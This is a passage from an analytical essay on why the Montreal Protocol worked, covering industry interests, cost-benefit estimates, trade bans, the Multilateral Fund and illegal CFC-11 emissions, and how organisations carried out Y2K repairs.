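Fewer than six large producers expected to share the market for substitutes, while the costs were spread across many companies and households. This made the treaty politically easier, because the likely winners were well organised and most of the losers had too little at stake to fight it.

The American rules would also benefit producers by making CFCs scarce. The government limited CFC production and, as staff of the Federal Trade Commission noted, planned to give all the production permits to existing domestic producers. Scarcity would raise CFC prices, and the producers would keep the difference. In its *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988), the EPA estimated these extra payments at $1.9 to $7.3 billion up to 2000. It warned that they might reward companies for holding back substitutes. If CFC users adapted slowly, a one-year delay in substitutes would add $2.7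 billion.

Congress took some of this windfall away with a tax on CFCs. In 1990 the tax was $1.37 a pound, about twice the price of the CFCs themselves, according to the Institute for Local Self-Reliance's *CFC Phaseout*. Congress also restricted some of the substitutes that DuPont was counting on, and electronics manufacturers found ways to do without its chemicals. DuPont gained less than it had hoped, though only its expectations matter for explaining what it did in 1986.

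The clearest losers among companies were small CFC producers, especially in developing countries, which lacked the technology to make the new compounds. Consumers who owned equipment that ran on CFCs also lost. By 1995, according to The Spokesman-Review, the refrigerant for car air conditioners had reached about $20 a pound in the shops. Drivers paid as much as $80 for a recharge, or $800 to convert the system to a new coolant. The Christian Science Monitor reported that a man in Manhattan had paid $300 each to have two air conditioners readied for the summer.

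These losers did have political influence. As DuPont prepared to stop production in 1994, American car makers pointed out that 140 million cars would still need CFCs for servicing. The US government, which had been trying to speed up the phase-out, then had to ask DuPont to keep producing for another year. But motorists only faced these bills years after governments had agreed the treaty, so motorists' complaints could only delay its last stage. The problem might have been harder to solve if motorists had known in 1987 what they would pay.

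Estimates of the cost vary with who made them. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, which opposes regulation, predicted in *The High Cost Of Cool* that the phase-out would cost between $44.5 and $99.4 billion over a decade for refrigeration and air conditioning in the United States alone. The National Academies put the whole American phase-out at about $2 billion a year, less than half the annual average of the institute's lowest estimate. Even the institute's highest estimate comes to around $40 a year for each American, which is a real cost but one that would be hard to build a mass movement around.

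### Why European companies resisted

If profit explains DuPont's decision, Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI) in Britain and Atochem in France should have wanted a treaty too. They were large chemical companies with the skills to make substitutes, and Maxwell and Briscoe think their long-term interests were the same as DuPont's. Yet European producers would accept a limit on CFCs only if it left room for growth, and Atochem opposed the treaty until the negotiations ended. The British government, which listened closely to ICI, was one of the strongest opponents of deep cuts.

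Their short-term interests were different. They still had the spray-can market that American producers had lost, and CFC exports earned Britain substantial foreign currency. They also suspected that DuPont was ahead of them in developing substitutes. If so, a quick treaty would give DuPont the market.

Hoechst, the largest German producer, changed its position later and under pressure. CFCs made up only 0.5 percent of its turnover. Greenpeace had begun to campaign against it, and in December 1988 a parliamentary commission called for a 95 percent cut. Hoechst responded by accepting an eventual phase-out, and in April 1989 it set a target date of 1995. Falkner notes that the company was already moving from bulk chemicals to more profitable specialised ones, so it also had commercial reasons for the change.

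In both countries, companies discovered their interest in substitutes after customers or governments had turned against CFCs. This makes it hard to replace science with economic interest as the explanation for the treaty. DuPont had less to lose in 1986 because Molina and Rowland's warning had led Americans to stop buying CFC sprays in 1975. Falkner also rejects a purely economic explanation, because the producers had fought regulation for over ten years and accepted the treaty as a second-best outcome. They then used their control of the technology to influence how fast the phase-out went and which substitutes it allowed.

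### The American government's calculations

The US government's position also fits its economic interests. When it began to support international controls in 1983, it asked other countries to ban CFC sprays, which it had already done at home. Americans would benefit from the extra protection, while other countries would bear nearly all the cost.

By 1987 American officials were considering cuts in CFCs that would cost their own industries money. The EPA supported the cuts, but the White House budget office was sceptical. In May, Thomas Moore of the president's Council of Economic Advisers proposed a paragraph on costs and benefits for the officials' briefing paper. Moore (1987) wrote in *Ozone Background Paper* that a freeze on CFCs followed by a 20 percent cut would prevent about 992,900 deaths from skin cancer in the United States among people then alive or born by 2075. He valued those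 lives at $1,328 billion and put the cost of the cuts at no more than $13 billion, a ratio of about 100 to 1. He assumed that people would not change their behaviour to avoid the sun, which raised his estimate of the benefits, but he also left out cataracts, non-fatal cancers and all damage to crops and wildlife, which lowered it.

Five days later, the Domestic Policy Council's *Stratospheric Ozone* (1987) set out the aim of "an environmental policy in which the benefits outweigh the costs" and described the costs of inaction as "potentially enormous". Benedick later called the economists' study "a major break" in the argument within the administration. His remark is useful evidence here because he otherwise gave most of the credit to science and diplomacy.

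The best-known figures, from the EPA in 1988, compare three possible futures. The economist Scott Barrett used them in his book *Environment and Statecraft*, and Sunstein took them from there. The dollar amounts are for the United States only, in billions of 1985 dollars.

| | Benefits | Costs | Ozone loss by 2050 | Ozone loss by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | – | – | 15.7% | 50% |
| United States acts alone | 1,373 | 21 | 10.4% | 49% |
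| Montreal Protocol | 3,575 | 21 | 1.9% | 1.2% |

On these figures, the United States would have gained 65 times what it spent even if no other country had acted. The gain would have come from delaying the loss of ozone, since acting alone saves almost none by 2100 (last column). Many Americans would have lived out their lives under a thicker ozone layer before growing emissions from the rest of the world cancelled the effect.

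Most of the benefit comes from avoided deaths, which the EPA valued at $3 million each. It discounted future benefits by 2 percent a year, which makes a dollar of benefit a century from now worth 14 cents today. At 6 percent, that dollar would be worth less than a third of a cent, but when the EPA repeated the calculation at that rate, the value of the avoided deaths was still about 12 times the cost. The treaty would therefore still look like a bargain for the United States even if the estimates were cut heavily.

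The EPA published these figures in August 1988, eleven months after the signing, so they cannot have persuaded anyone to sign. Moore's memo is better evidence of what officials believed at the time, but it does not prove that the calculation decided the matter. A critic of Sunstein's argument at The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, objected that national policy does not always follow a country's total costs and benefits, because a small group with a lot to lose can often block a policy that would help everyone else. The group most able to block the treaty was the CFC industry, and DuPont had already changed sides. The calculation also depended on models of ozone loss, since Moore could put a price on the deaths only because scientists had forecast them. His memo is therefore as much evidence that the scientific warning influenced economists as it is evidence for a separate economic explanation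 of the treaty.

### Would countries have cut CFCs anyway?

Sunstein argues that the United States and some other countries had good reason to cut CFCs whatever anyone else did. In his view, this made ozone different from the usual account of environmental treaties. Economists often describe such treaties as a way out of a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does best by leaving the work to others, although all would be better off if everyone did it.

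Murdoch and Sandler (1997), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good*, tested a version of this idea on the cuts that countries made in the late 1980s. They concluded that the cuts fitted what game theorists call Nash behaviour, in which each country does what is best for itself given what the others are doing. Their working paper, *The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer*, attributed most of the differences between countries to national income and two measures of how much each country cared about the problem. On this reading, richer countries cut more because they wanted more protection and could pay for it, and the treaty's first targets largely matched what governments would have done anyway.

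The finding depends on disputed data. Wagner (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good?*, showed that many of the emission figures were estimates used to fill gaps in the record, and that they overstated the cuts compared with what countries reported to UNEP. He also suspected that the estimation method had helped create the link with national income. Murdoch and Sandler (2009) replied in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good and the Montreal Protocol* that the data were the information policymakers had at the time. That is a fair point about what governments believed their neighbours were doing, but it does little to support the theory if some of the cuts it is meant to explain never took place.

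Swanson and Mason (2002), in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, compared the emissions expected with and without cooperation and concluded that the treaty did make a difference. Sunstein also makes a weaker claim than Murdoch and Sandler, since he thinks that some countries would have cut less without an agreement, or not at all. European governments were still asking for a freeze in 1987, and developing countries saw so little benefit that they wanted payment for taking part.

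## The view that the treaty's rules made cooperation pay

Some scholars think the Montreal Protocol itself changed the cost of giving up CFCs, which explanations based on science or economic interest usually treat as a given. In their view, the treaty's rules made it expensive for countries to stay out, gave companies a reason to develop substitutes, and let governments tighten the cuts as they learned more. If they are right, the treaty partly created two of the enabling conditions, cheap substitutes and few losers, and negotiators facing another problem would not have to wait for both to hold.

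Edward Parson, who studies environmental policy, emphasised the expert panels that advised governments, most fully in his book *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003). The economist Scott Barrett has focused on the treaty's trade restrictions, and the economist Eugenie Dugoua has measured how much research on substitutes followed the signing.

### What governments agreed to in 1987

The original treaty covered five CFCs and three halons. Under the text printed in the British Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), each member had to hold its CFC consumption to the 1986 level from July 1989, then cut it to 80 percent of that level from July 1993 and 50 percent from July 1998. Halon consumption only had to stay at its 1986 level, starting in 1992.

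The last cut in CFCs would happen automatically unless two-thirds of the members, accounting for two-thirds of total consumption, voted to stop it. Opponents of the cut therefore needed a large majority, whereas in most negotiations the supporters have to win a majority.

The treaty limited consumption of CFCs, which it defined as production plus imports minus exports. It also limited production, on nearly the same timetable. Negotiators had argued about which of the two to control, and according to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997), they chose both so that no region would gain a commercial advantage. Producers could exceed their limit by 10 percent of the 1986 level, and later by 15 percent, mainly to supply developing countries that might otherwise have built their own CFC factories.

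The limit applied to all five CFCs together, weighted by how much ozone each could destroy. A tonne of CFC-11 counted as one tonne, and a tonne of CFC-113 counted as 0.8 tonnes. This let each country start with whichever CFCs were easiest to replace, which made the early cuts cheaper.

A developing country could delay each of the treaty's steps by ten years as long as it consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of ozone-depleting substances per person a year. Negotiators thought this would do little extra harm because such countries used so little in 1987, but the rule allowed them to use much more. A country of a billion people could have consumed 300,000 tonnes a year under the rule, while all developing countries together were using about 200,000 tonnes in 1997.

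The ten-year delay also split the world market. By 1997 African governments were complaining about imports of used refrigerators that ran on CFCs, because these tied their countries to a technology the rest of the world was abandoning. *Who will win the ozone game?*, a game-theory analysis of the treaty, describes the delay as a cause of instability.

### The ban on trade with non-members

If only some countries limit CFCs, production can move to the others. Economists call this leakage. It reduces the benefit to the ozone layer, and the countries that act lose business to those that don't.

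The treaty restricted members' trade with countries outside it. From January 1990, members could not import CFCs or halons from non-members. From 1993, developing countries in the treaty could not export them to non-members either. Under the 1987 text, other members could still export to non-members but could no longer subtract those exports when calculating their consumption, which gave exporters a reason to press their customers to join. Later amendments banned these exports.

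The restrictions also covered products. A list that took effect in May 1992 included refrigerators, car air conditioners, most aerosols and portable fire extinguishers. Members had a year to ban imports from non-members of any listed product that contained the original CFCs or halons. Governments had also agreed to consider banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with a CFC solvent. In 1993 an expert panel advised against this because traces of the chemicals would be very expensive or impossible to detect.

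A non-member could avoid the restrictions if it supplied data showing that it met the same limits and the members agreed. The ban therefore penalised countries for continuing to use CFCs, not simply for refusing to sign.

Barrett (2008) writes in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that members never imposed the trade restrictions, because the threat was enough. But the import bans did come into force, so his claim is right only if he means that few countries stayed outside the treaty long enough to suffer from them.

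### A game with ten countries

A small game with invented numbers shows how such a threat can work. Ten identical countries each decide whether to cut their use of CFCs. A country that cuts loses 5, and each cut gives every country 1, including the one that makes it. If all ten cut, each gains 10 and loses 5, so each is better off by 5.

But a country that stays out saves the 5 and gives up only the 1 that its own cut would have brought it, so it gains 4 however many others cut. If every country reasons this way, nobody cuts and everyone ends up with nothing, which is the prisoner's dilemma.

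Now suppose members refuse to trade with outsiders in CFCs and products containing them, and an outsider loses 0.8 for each member that refuses. When five other countries have joined, an outsider loses 4 in trade, exactly what it saves by not cutting CFCs. When six have joined, it loses 4.8 and would be better off joining.

| Other countries that have joined | Result of joining | Result of staying out, no trade ban | Result of staying out, with trade ban |
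|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −1 | 3 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 2 | 6 | 1.2 |
| 9 | 5 | 9 | 1.8 |

The ban makes universal membership stable, because a country that left would see its payoff drop from 5 to 1.8. But the ban doesn't get the treaty started. A world with no members is also stable, because the first country to join would lose 4. Once membership passes a tipping point between these two extremes, the remaining countries join out of self-interest.

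The Montreal Protocol had a rule that helped cooperation start. The treaty would take effect only after at least eleven countries, together accounting for two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption, had ratified it. In the game, an agreement that binds nobody until seven countries have joined has the same effect. A country that signs early risks nothing, because it doesn't have to cut until there are enough members to make joining worthwhile.

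The dates fit this account. The United States ratified in April 1988 and European countries in December, just before the treaty took effect on 1 January 1989. By early November 1989, two months before the import ban began, thirteen countries that had not signed the treaty earlier, including Malaysia, Nigeria and Singapore, had also joined it. They may have had other reasons for joining.

*Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation* (Wagner, 2016) used ratification dates to estimate how countries influenced each other's decisions. According to *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019), the results show that early members caused others to join because of the trade restriction. This is the best available evidence that the real treaty had a tipping point, though it depends on whether the model correctly explains why governments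 ratified when they did.

The game shows that a trade ban can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a problem of getting enough countries to join together, even if the cost of cutting stays the same and nobody cares more about ozone. It assumes that the countries are identical, that outsiders believe members will carry out the ban, and that members lose nothing from the ban. The last assumption is the most doubtful because trade normally benefits both sides. If a member also lost 0.8 for every country still outside, a country would gain by joining only once eight others had joined.

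Barrett and Dannenberg studied a related game in which outsiders can retaliate with tariffs of their own. Retaliation makes it more likely that nobody cooperates, and even where full cooperation is possible, countries may not reach it. They also had groups play the game in a laboratory. When a single player could commit the whole group to linking trade with the public good, groups attempted the link more often but coordinated less well. When a majority large enough to pass the tipping point had to agree, groups attempted it less often but succeeded more often, and were better off overall. This favours a ban that many countries negotiate together, as they did in Montreal, over penalties that each country imposes alone.

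### How governments tightened the cuts

The cuts agreed in 1987 were too small to protect the ozone layer, so it mattered a great deal how easily governments could change them. Members could agree to "adjust" the cuts for chemicals that the treaty already covered. They had to seek consensus first, but if that failed, a two-thirds majority could decide, provided it accounted for at least half of members' total consumption of those chemicals. The decision normally bound every member six months after the official notice, including those that had voted against it, and no parliament had to ratify it.

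In practice, members reached these decisions by consensus, according to the OECD. The possibility of a vote may still have mattered, because a country that knows it can be outvoted has less to gain from holding out.

Adding a new chemical was much slower because it required an amendment, which bound only the countries that ratified it. By 1997, 163 countries had ratified the original treaty, 116 the London amendment of 1990, and 72 the Copenhagen amendment of 1992. But a country that had not ratified an amendment counted as a non-member for trade in the chemicals that amendment added, so the trade ban also gave existing members a reason to ratify the amendments.

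Before voting for deeper cuts, governments needed to know which were feasible. The companies that knew most about this had a reason to exaggerate the difficulty. In 1987 American industries uniformly argued that no acceptable, affordable alternatives existed. The treaty required members to review the cuts in 1990 and at least every four years after that, consulting expert panels each time. In 1989 the members set up four panels, on atmospheric science, environmental effects, technology and economics.

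Parson gives particular credit to the panels of technology experts, many of whom worked for companies that made or used CFCs. Engineers from rival companies compared what they had tried, solved some of the problems together, and told governments how much each use of CFCs could be cut. A company that said a cut was impossible then had to convince engineers who did the same work. In Parson's account, the panels helped create the substitutes as well as reporting on them.

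Members used both procedures in London in June 1990. They replaced the 50 percent cut with a complete phase-out by 2000, and extended controls to ten more CFCs and to the solvents carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform. In Copenhagen two years later, they moved the deadline for ending CFC production in developed countries forward to the end of 1995. The political scientist Elizabeth DeSombre finds this ability to adapt impressive because negotiations had begun when both the damage and the cost of preventing it were uncertain.

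These procedures probably changed how quickly governments could respond to pressure for deeper cuts, and whether those cuts applied to everyone. They don't explain why governments wanted the cuts. The Ozone Trends Panel's 1988 report would have increased the pressure under any set of rules.

### Paying developing countries to join

The ten-year delay gave developing countries more time but no money, and it did not attract the two largest, China and India. Neither was on the list of countries that had signed or joined the treaty when Britain printed it in March 1990.

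At the London meeting, members agreed to create what became the Multilateral Fund. Developed countries would pay into it to cover the "agreed incremental costs" of compliance in developing countries, meaning the extra expense of doing without CFCs. The amended treaty stated that developing countries' ability to meet their obligations would depend on this money and on the transfer of technology. Half of the fund's fourteen-member committee comes from developing countries, and any vote needs a two-thirds majority in each half, so rich countries can't outvote the others.

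The fund's first budget was $160 million for 1991 to 1993, plus $80 million to cover India and China joining the treaty. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The treaty had already let both countries delay the costs of complying, and the fund meant that others would pay most of those costs.

A change to the game shows why a trade ban might need this help. Suppose nine countries have joined and the tenth has a large home market, so it loses only 0.4 in trade for each member. Staying out costs it 3.6 but saves it 4, so it stays out. A grant of 1 is enough to make it join. Its cut is worth 1 to each of the other nine countries, so together they gain 9 from a grant that costs them 1.

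Nobody has shown how much of China's or India's decision was due to the fund and how much to the trade ban. *Who will win the ozone game?* argues that developing countries had a strong bargaining position over such payments but did not use it. If so, they might have been able to obtain more.

In 1997 the World Bank was managing $250 million of the fund's projects, which it expected to end the use of more than 50,000 tonnes of ozone-depleting substances, about a quarter of what developing countries were still using. That works out to less than $5,000 per tonne. The money arrived slowly, especially in the first years, and members were still trying to speed it up in 1997. According to Barrett, contributions had reached $2.27 billion by July 2007.

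### Did the substitutes come first?

Most substitutes for CFCs were still years from the market when governments signed the treaty, but that alone doesn't show that the treaty produced them. Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, looked for its effect by counting documents that mentioned any of fourteen compounds experts had identified as leading candidates to replace CFCs. She found 1,926 scientific articles published since 1970 and 3,270 American patents granted since 1976.

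Both counts were low until 1987 and then climbed steeply. This could have reflected a general boom in chemical research, so Dugoua compared the substitutes with industrial chemicals unrelated to ozone. She drew these from an American list of hazardous air pollutants, which includes benzene and formaldehyde, and chose the 28 with the most similar trends before the treaty. She also allowed for differences in the subjects the documents covered.

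From 1988 to 1992, each substitute appeared in about 21 more patents a year than expected from the comparison, an increase of almost 400 percent over the pre-treaty average of 5.4. For articles, the increase up to 1995 was more than 500 percent.

More than a third of the patents named several substitutes, and this method counts each of those patents once for every substitute it names. Dugoua therefore repeated the test with all fourteen compounds treated as one, and compared them with a weighted mix of other chemicals that matched their history before the treaty. The increases fell to about 135 percent for patents and 177 percent for articles. These figures are safer, and they still mean that research more than doubled.

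Dugoua found that patents on substitutes rose gradually, with no rush in the months after the treaty was signed in September 1987. If companies had already invented the substitutes and kept them secret until a treaty created a market, they should have rushed to patent them before a competitor did. Of the companies that patented substitutes after 1987, 87 percent had never done so before, although the experienced minority filed more than half of the patents. However, within weeks of the signing, DuPont and Allied, another chemical company, applied for patents that later inventors cited heavily, which suggests that both had a head start on some technologies.

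It is harder to show that the treaty itself caused the increase. The rise in patents became statistically clear only in 1989, after the Ozone Trends Panel had reported and DuPont had announced that it would stop making CFCs. Dugoua's estimate also includes the effects of later amendments and the national laws that implemented them. She argues that consumer pressure was not the main cause, because patents also increased for substitutes with purely industrial uses. But companies could have started research because the new science led them to expect stricter regulation.

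The claim that substitutes came first is true only of the molecules. Chemists had patented some of these compounds in the 1930s, but most of the work of turning them into usable products came after 1987. Patents on HFC-134a, one of the most promising, rose from about one a year before 1987 to about 30 a year over the next three years.

The treaty also didn't require every substitute to be ready at once. Companies could make the first cuts by recycling CFCs and wasting less, which gave them time to work on refrigeration and air conditioning. The OECD cites case studies which found that many American industries eliminated CFCs faster, more cheaply or with greater environmental benefits than anyone had predicted.

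### The illegal CFC-11

The treaty relies on members to report their own production, imports and exports, which makes cheating possible. By the mid-1990s smuggling had become a serious problem. In 1997 members agreed to require licences for all imports and exports of the controlled substances. But they were less willing to punish each other than to punish countries outside the treaty, and they rejected a proposal to ban trade with members that failed to set up a licensing system.

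The best-known violation came later and involved CFC-11, which manufacturers had once used widely to make insulating foam. Officially reported production was close to zero from 2006. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and his colleagues reported in *Nature* that emissions had risen by about a quarter since 2012. They noticed because the amount of CFC-11 in the air was falling much more slowly than it should have. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also grown, which pointed to a new source in the north, and measurements in Hawaii suggested that the source was in eastern Asia.

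A year later Matthew Rigby and his colleagues traced 40 to 60 percent of the global increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei, using measurements from islands in South Korea and Japan and models of how the wind had carried the gas there. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had meanwhile contacted Chinese foam makers, and 18 companies admitted using CFC-11. The Chinese authorities inspected factories and closed illegal production sites. By 2019 global emissions had fallen to about their level before the increase.

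The violation ended within about two years of its discovery, and no country had to impose trade sanctions. But members' own reports had not shown it for years. Scientists detected it because CFC-11 spreads through the whole atmosphere, where anyone with the right instruments can measure it, though they could not tell where the rest of the increase came from. The foam makers used CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives, so decades after the treaty, substitutes were still not cheap enough to make enforcement unnecessary.

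A newer gap is that the treaty's definition of production now excludes substances that factories use up as raw materials for other chemicals, on the assumption that little of them escapes. Emissions from this use are rising, and they are part of the possible delay in the ozone layer's recovery that Down To Earth reported. Members would have to change the exemption to solve this, because better enforcement would not stop legal production.

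### Do such rules work only when the stakes are modest?

Many economists think the treaty's rules succeeded because they required little beyond what countries would have done anyway. According to a theory Barrett published in 1994, large groups of countries keep an agreement only when cutting emissions is cheap, in which case most would have cut them without an agreement. The Montreal Protocol was a leading example. Sandler and Murdoch reached a similar conclusion from the cuts of the late 1980s, although the data are in dispute.

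Barrett has since given the treaty's design much more credit, writing that protecting the ozone layer looks easy only in hindsight. He still calls the starting conditions "unusually favourable", because ozone loss harmed every country and the companies that made CFCs were best placed to make the replacements. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* adds that the danger was easy to explain and reasonable substitutes were available. It also gives the trade bans some credit for stopping industries from moving to countries outside the treaty.

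The ten-country game supports the objection up to a point. An outsider loses at most 7.2 in trade, when all nine other countries have joined. If a cut cost 10 instead of 5, staying out would save 9, so joining would leave a country worse off however many others had joined. A harsher penalty would in theory make joining worthwhile, but Barrett points out that threats usually become less credible as they get harsher, because carrying them out also hurts the countries that made them.

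Dugoua replies that costs don't stay fixed. The 1987 treaty required only what industry thought it could manage, and the research that followed made a complete phase-out cheaper than it had looked. In the game, suppose a first agreement requires the cut that costs 5, and what companies learn from making it lowers the cost of the harder cut from 10 to 7. A country that stays out of a second agreement then saves 6, which is less than the 7.2 it can lose as an outsider, so countries can agree to the harder cut even though they couldn't at the start.

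This account fits the move from a 50 percent cut in 1987 to a phase-out in 1990, and it is a good argument against the claim that the treaty changed nothing. A modest first step may not work for every problem, though, because research has to lower the cost enough, and for CFCs chemists already knew which compounds to work on.

The same tools have been harder to use against climate change. Countries would have to restrict trade according to how much carbon dioxide was released in making each product, which is difficult to calculate even for two identical goods from the same country. Barrett told Inside Climate News for *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* that moving India away from coal would have required both an offer to pay the extra cost of cleaner energy and a penalty for refusing.

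In 2008 he recommended separate climate agreements for different gases and industries, and suggested that a treaty like Montreal might suit HFCs. These are substitutes for CFCs that don't harm ozone but warm the climate strongly. In 2016 governments amended the Montreal Protocol itself to phase them down, and by January 2026, 172 countries had ratified the amendment.

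## The view that Y2K repairs prevented serious failures

Each company and public body had to find and repair the Y2K faults in its own systems, and no treaty required the work. Many of the people who did or oversaw the repairs believe they prevented serious failures. If they are right, a very large number of separate organizations acted on a warning in time, with governments mostly urging and helping them.

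John Koskinen made the boldest claim. He chaired the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, which Clinton created by executive order in 1998 to coordinate the American effort. In *What Happened to Y2K?* (2000), he told the Office of International Information Programs in January 2000 that he thought that if everyone had stopped work two years earlier, the New York Stock Exchange could not have opened on 3 January, banks would have struggled to work out what they owed, and payroll systems would have failed. He expected that telephones and some power systems would have deteriorated more slowly. Koskinen based this on conversations with experts, but nobody can test it, and he had his own record to defend.

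After 35 hearings, the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem concluded in *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) that the spending was justified, given what witnesses and researchers had said in 1998 and early 1999, when the risks of doing nothing looked too serious to accept. The spending could be justified on that basis even if some of the work later proved unnecessary.

The National Research Council's *Strategic Management of Information and Communication Technology* (2007) is one of the few detailed studies of a single organisation's Y2K work. It covers the US Air Force, where the work took more than five years and involved thousands of people at 108 bases. The Council suggests that such studies are rare because many people dismissed Y2K as a hoax once nothing dramatic had happened.

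### How the work was done

An organisation first had to list every program and device that might use dates, and many had never made such a list. Peter de Jager, a Canadian programmer whose 1993 article "Doomsday 2000" spread the warning, said in an oral history by Columbia Engineering that a bank could easily have more than 50,000 programs. One oil company had more than 40,000 microprocessors on its offshore platforms. Owners also needed the source code, the version of a program that people can read and change. Thomas once asked 60 IT directors from one large British group whether they could rebuild their key systems without introducing errors, and none was confident of it. Programmers had often kept the latest versions in their own directories, without documentation, and then left the company.

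The next step was to assess which systems mattered most and which had faults. The food company Kraft tested 832 of the small computers that control its production lines. Only 83 used dates, and about three of those, less than half a percent of the total, had a fault. Kraft could not have found them without checking the others. It considered all 832 critical, because it would have to stop any line that might be undercooking food.

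Programmers then had to choose a repair. A program might store a loan's due date of 15 June 2003 as 030615 and read the year as 1903. One repair, called date expansion, changes the record to 20030615. This removes the ambiguity permanently, but programmers have to lengthen every date in the file and change every program that reads it. If other companies use the same data, they have to change their programs too.

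The cheaper repair, called windowing, leaves the record as 030615. The programmer adds a rule that years from 00 to 49 belong to the 2000s and years from 50 to 99 to the 1900s, so the program reads 03 as 2003. This change is easier to test because the stored data stays the same. But if the same loan were due on 15 June 2050, the program would store the date as 500615 and read the year as 1950. The fault can return well before 2050, since a thirty-year mortgage signed in 2020 ends in 2050.

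Windowing works only if connected systems use the same cut-off. Thomas gives the example of a window that ends in 2019. A program with that window reads 30 as 1930, while one with the window described above reads it as 2030. He adds that nobody knows how many systems are still approaching the end of their window.

Some companies bought new systems instead of repairing old ones. Suppliers and consultants often recommended this because it earned them more. Many customers then added new features, which delayed the projects, and some had to cut testing short to finish by the end of 1999.

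Testing was expensive because a repair can introduce new faults. In *The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States*, a report for the US Commerce Department, Brown and Campbell (1999) cite estimates that testing took up to half of the total cost. Some experts found that 5 to 10 percent of repaired software was still defective after extensive checks. Testers commonly set a system's clock to just before midnight on 31 December 1999 and watched what happened. In one such exercise at an Air Force base in Mississippi, systems that were supposed to be compliant still showed faults, according to *Managing ICT Risk*, a chapter of the National Academies' Air Force study.

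Finally, organisations made contingency plans for the faults they had missed. Most Air Force units planned to go back to pen and paper. The US emergency agency, FEMA, had about 800 people on duty over the New Year, and Japan planned to have 100,000 computer specialists on call. The Senate Special Committee thinks extra staff and manual work kept some faults from becoming failures. Repairs were therefore not the only reason the year started quietly.

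### Who made organisations act

Programmers could not start this work until someone agreed to pay for it. The auditors' letters of 1997 gave company boards a strong reason to pay, because directors need auditors to approve their accounts. *Comparing Y2K and Climate Change* (Harihareswara, 2019), a blog post based on a few hours' reading of the research, examines the popular idea that public panic forced managers to act. It concludes that the media mattered, but that insurers, auditors, regulators and industry groups were crucial too.

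The US Securities and Exchange Commission reminded listed companies that its disclosure rules covered Y2K, and took action against brokers that failed to report on their readiness. The rules did not work well at first. In March 1998 companies were still disclosing little, and some did not mention Y2K because they thought it posed no material threat to their business.

Bank supervisors were quicker. Central banks and market regulators shared information through the central banks' joint institution in Basel, Switzerland. One series of tests covered 34 payment systems and 500 financial institutions. American banks together spent more than $9 billion.

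Customers put pressure on their suppliers. Visa found that about a tenth of card machines could not handle cards that expired after 1999. It asked banks to temporarily stop issuing such cards, and later prepared to fine banks every month until their systems worked. Many buyers also demanded written assurances that products were compliant. These assurances were of limited use, because a component might work alone and fail in combination with others. Suppliers also had a conflict of interest, and some refused to certify equipment they knew contained no clock, so that customers would have to replace it.

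Fear of lawsuits made companies reluctant to share what they knew about Y2K problems. In October 1998 Congress passed the Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act, which limited companies' liability for good-faith statements about Y2K. It also eased their worry that sharing information with competitors might break antitrust law. The Y2K Act of July 1999 discouraged frivolous lawsuits and allowed some defendants to defend themselves by showing that they had made a reasonable effort to prevent failures.

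The second law gave managers a reason to document everything they did. In the Air Force this became a duty of "due diligence", which nobody defined, and officers had to sign a certificate for each system. According to one unit, the auditors' position was "If it's got power, check it." Legal pressure got the work done, but it also made it hard to decide that a device was not worth checking.

Governments mainly spread information and repaired their own systems. Britain set up an agency called Taskforce 2000 in 1996 and, after the 1997 election, a better-funded one called Action 2000, whose budget grew from £1 million to £17 million. About 120 countries sent representatives to a UN meeting in December 1998, though Koskinen thought that perhaps half of them were unsure what the problem was. 173 countries took part in a meeting the following June. The International Y2K Cooperation Center, created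 between the two meetings with World Bank money, sent out regular bulletins and helped countries share what they had learned. By its own account, it "did not solve the Y2K problem" but helped the people who were solving it (International Y2K Cooperation Center, 2000).

### Why no treaty was needed

A company that repaired its payroll program could pay its staff in January 2000 whatever other companies did, whereas a country that cut its use of CFCs paid the full cost and shared the benefit with the whole world. The International Y2K Cooperation Center noted that the main responsibility lay with the organisations that delivered services, which would also be the first to suffer if their systems failed.

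According to Brown and Campbell, a company should repair a system if the repair costs less than the damage from a failure multiplied by the chance of one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a repair costs $1 million and that an unrepaired system has a 10 percent chance of a failure that would cost the company $30 million. The expected loss is $3 million, so the company will pay for the repair without being told to.

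The calculation can go wrong when a failure mostly hurts others. Suppose the company is a small electricity supplier that would lose only $5 million, while its customers would lose $50 million. Its own expected loss is $0.5 million, so it saves money by doing nothing, although the total expected loss is $5.5 million. Regulators therefore paid most attention to utilities and similar companies. Brown and Campbell think publicity also helped, since companies knew that any failure would be in the news.

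They also credit the US government for refusing to take over the problem, because companies that expected a rescue might have done less. China at first suggested that foreign suppliers should fix the faulty products they had sold, but changed its approach when it saw how complex the problem was.

Responsibility for Y2K repairs was clear, but it was spread across the millions of organisations that ran computers, whereas a handful of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs. Action on a warning therefore does not always require a few powerful decision-makers. It may be enough that each organisation knows which part of the problem is its own and would be harmed by neglecting it.

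### What the fixed date did

Nobody could extend the deadline past 31 December 1999, and most companies aimed to finish by December 1998 to leave time for surprises. The fixed deadline also made it easier to get money. Koskinen pointed out that no executive could have excused a major failure in the first week of January by saying how much money the company had saved. The US government's first Y2K budget was less than $3 billion, but the work proved harder than expected and the total rose to about $8.5 billion, including emergency funds from Congress.

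The fixed deadline also meant fewer interruptions. Paul Ingevaldson, who ran technology for the hardware chain Ace, told Columbia Engineering that Y2K was one of the few projects in which users did not keep asking for changes partway through. Similarly, Thomas expects the risks from insecure software to keep growing because there is no deadline to make anyone act urgently.

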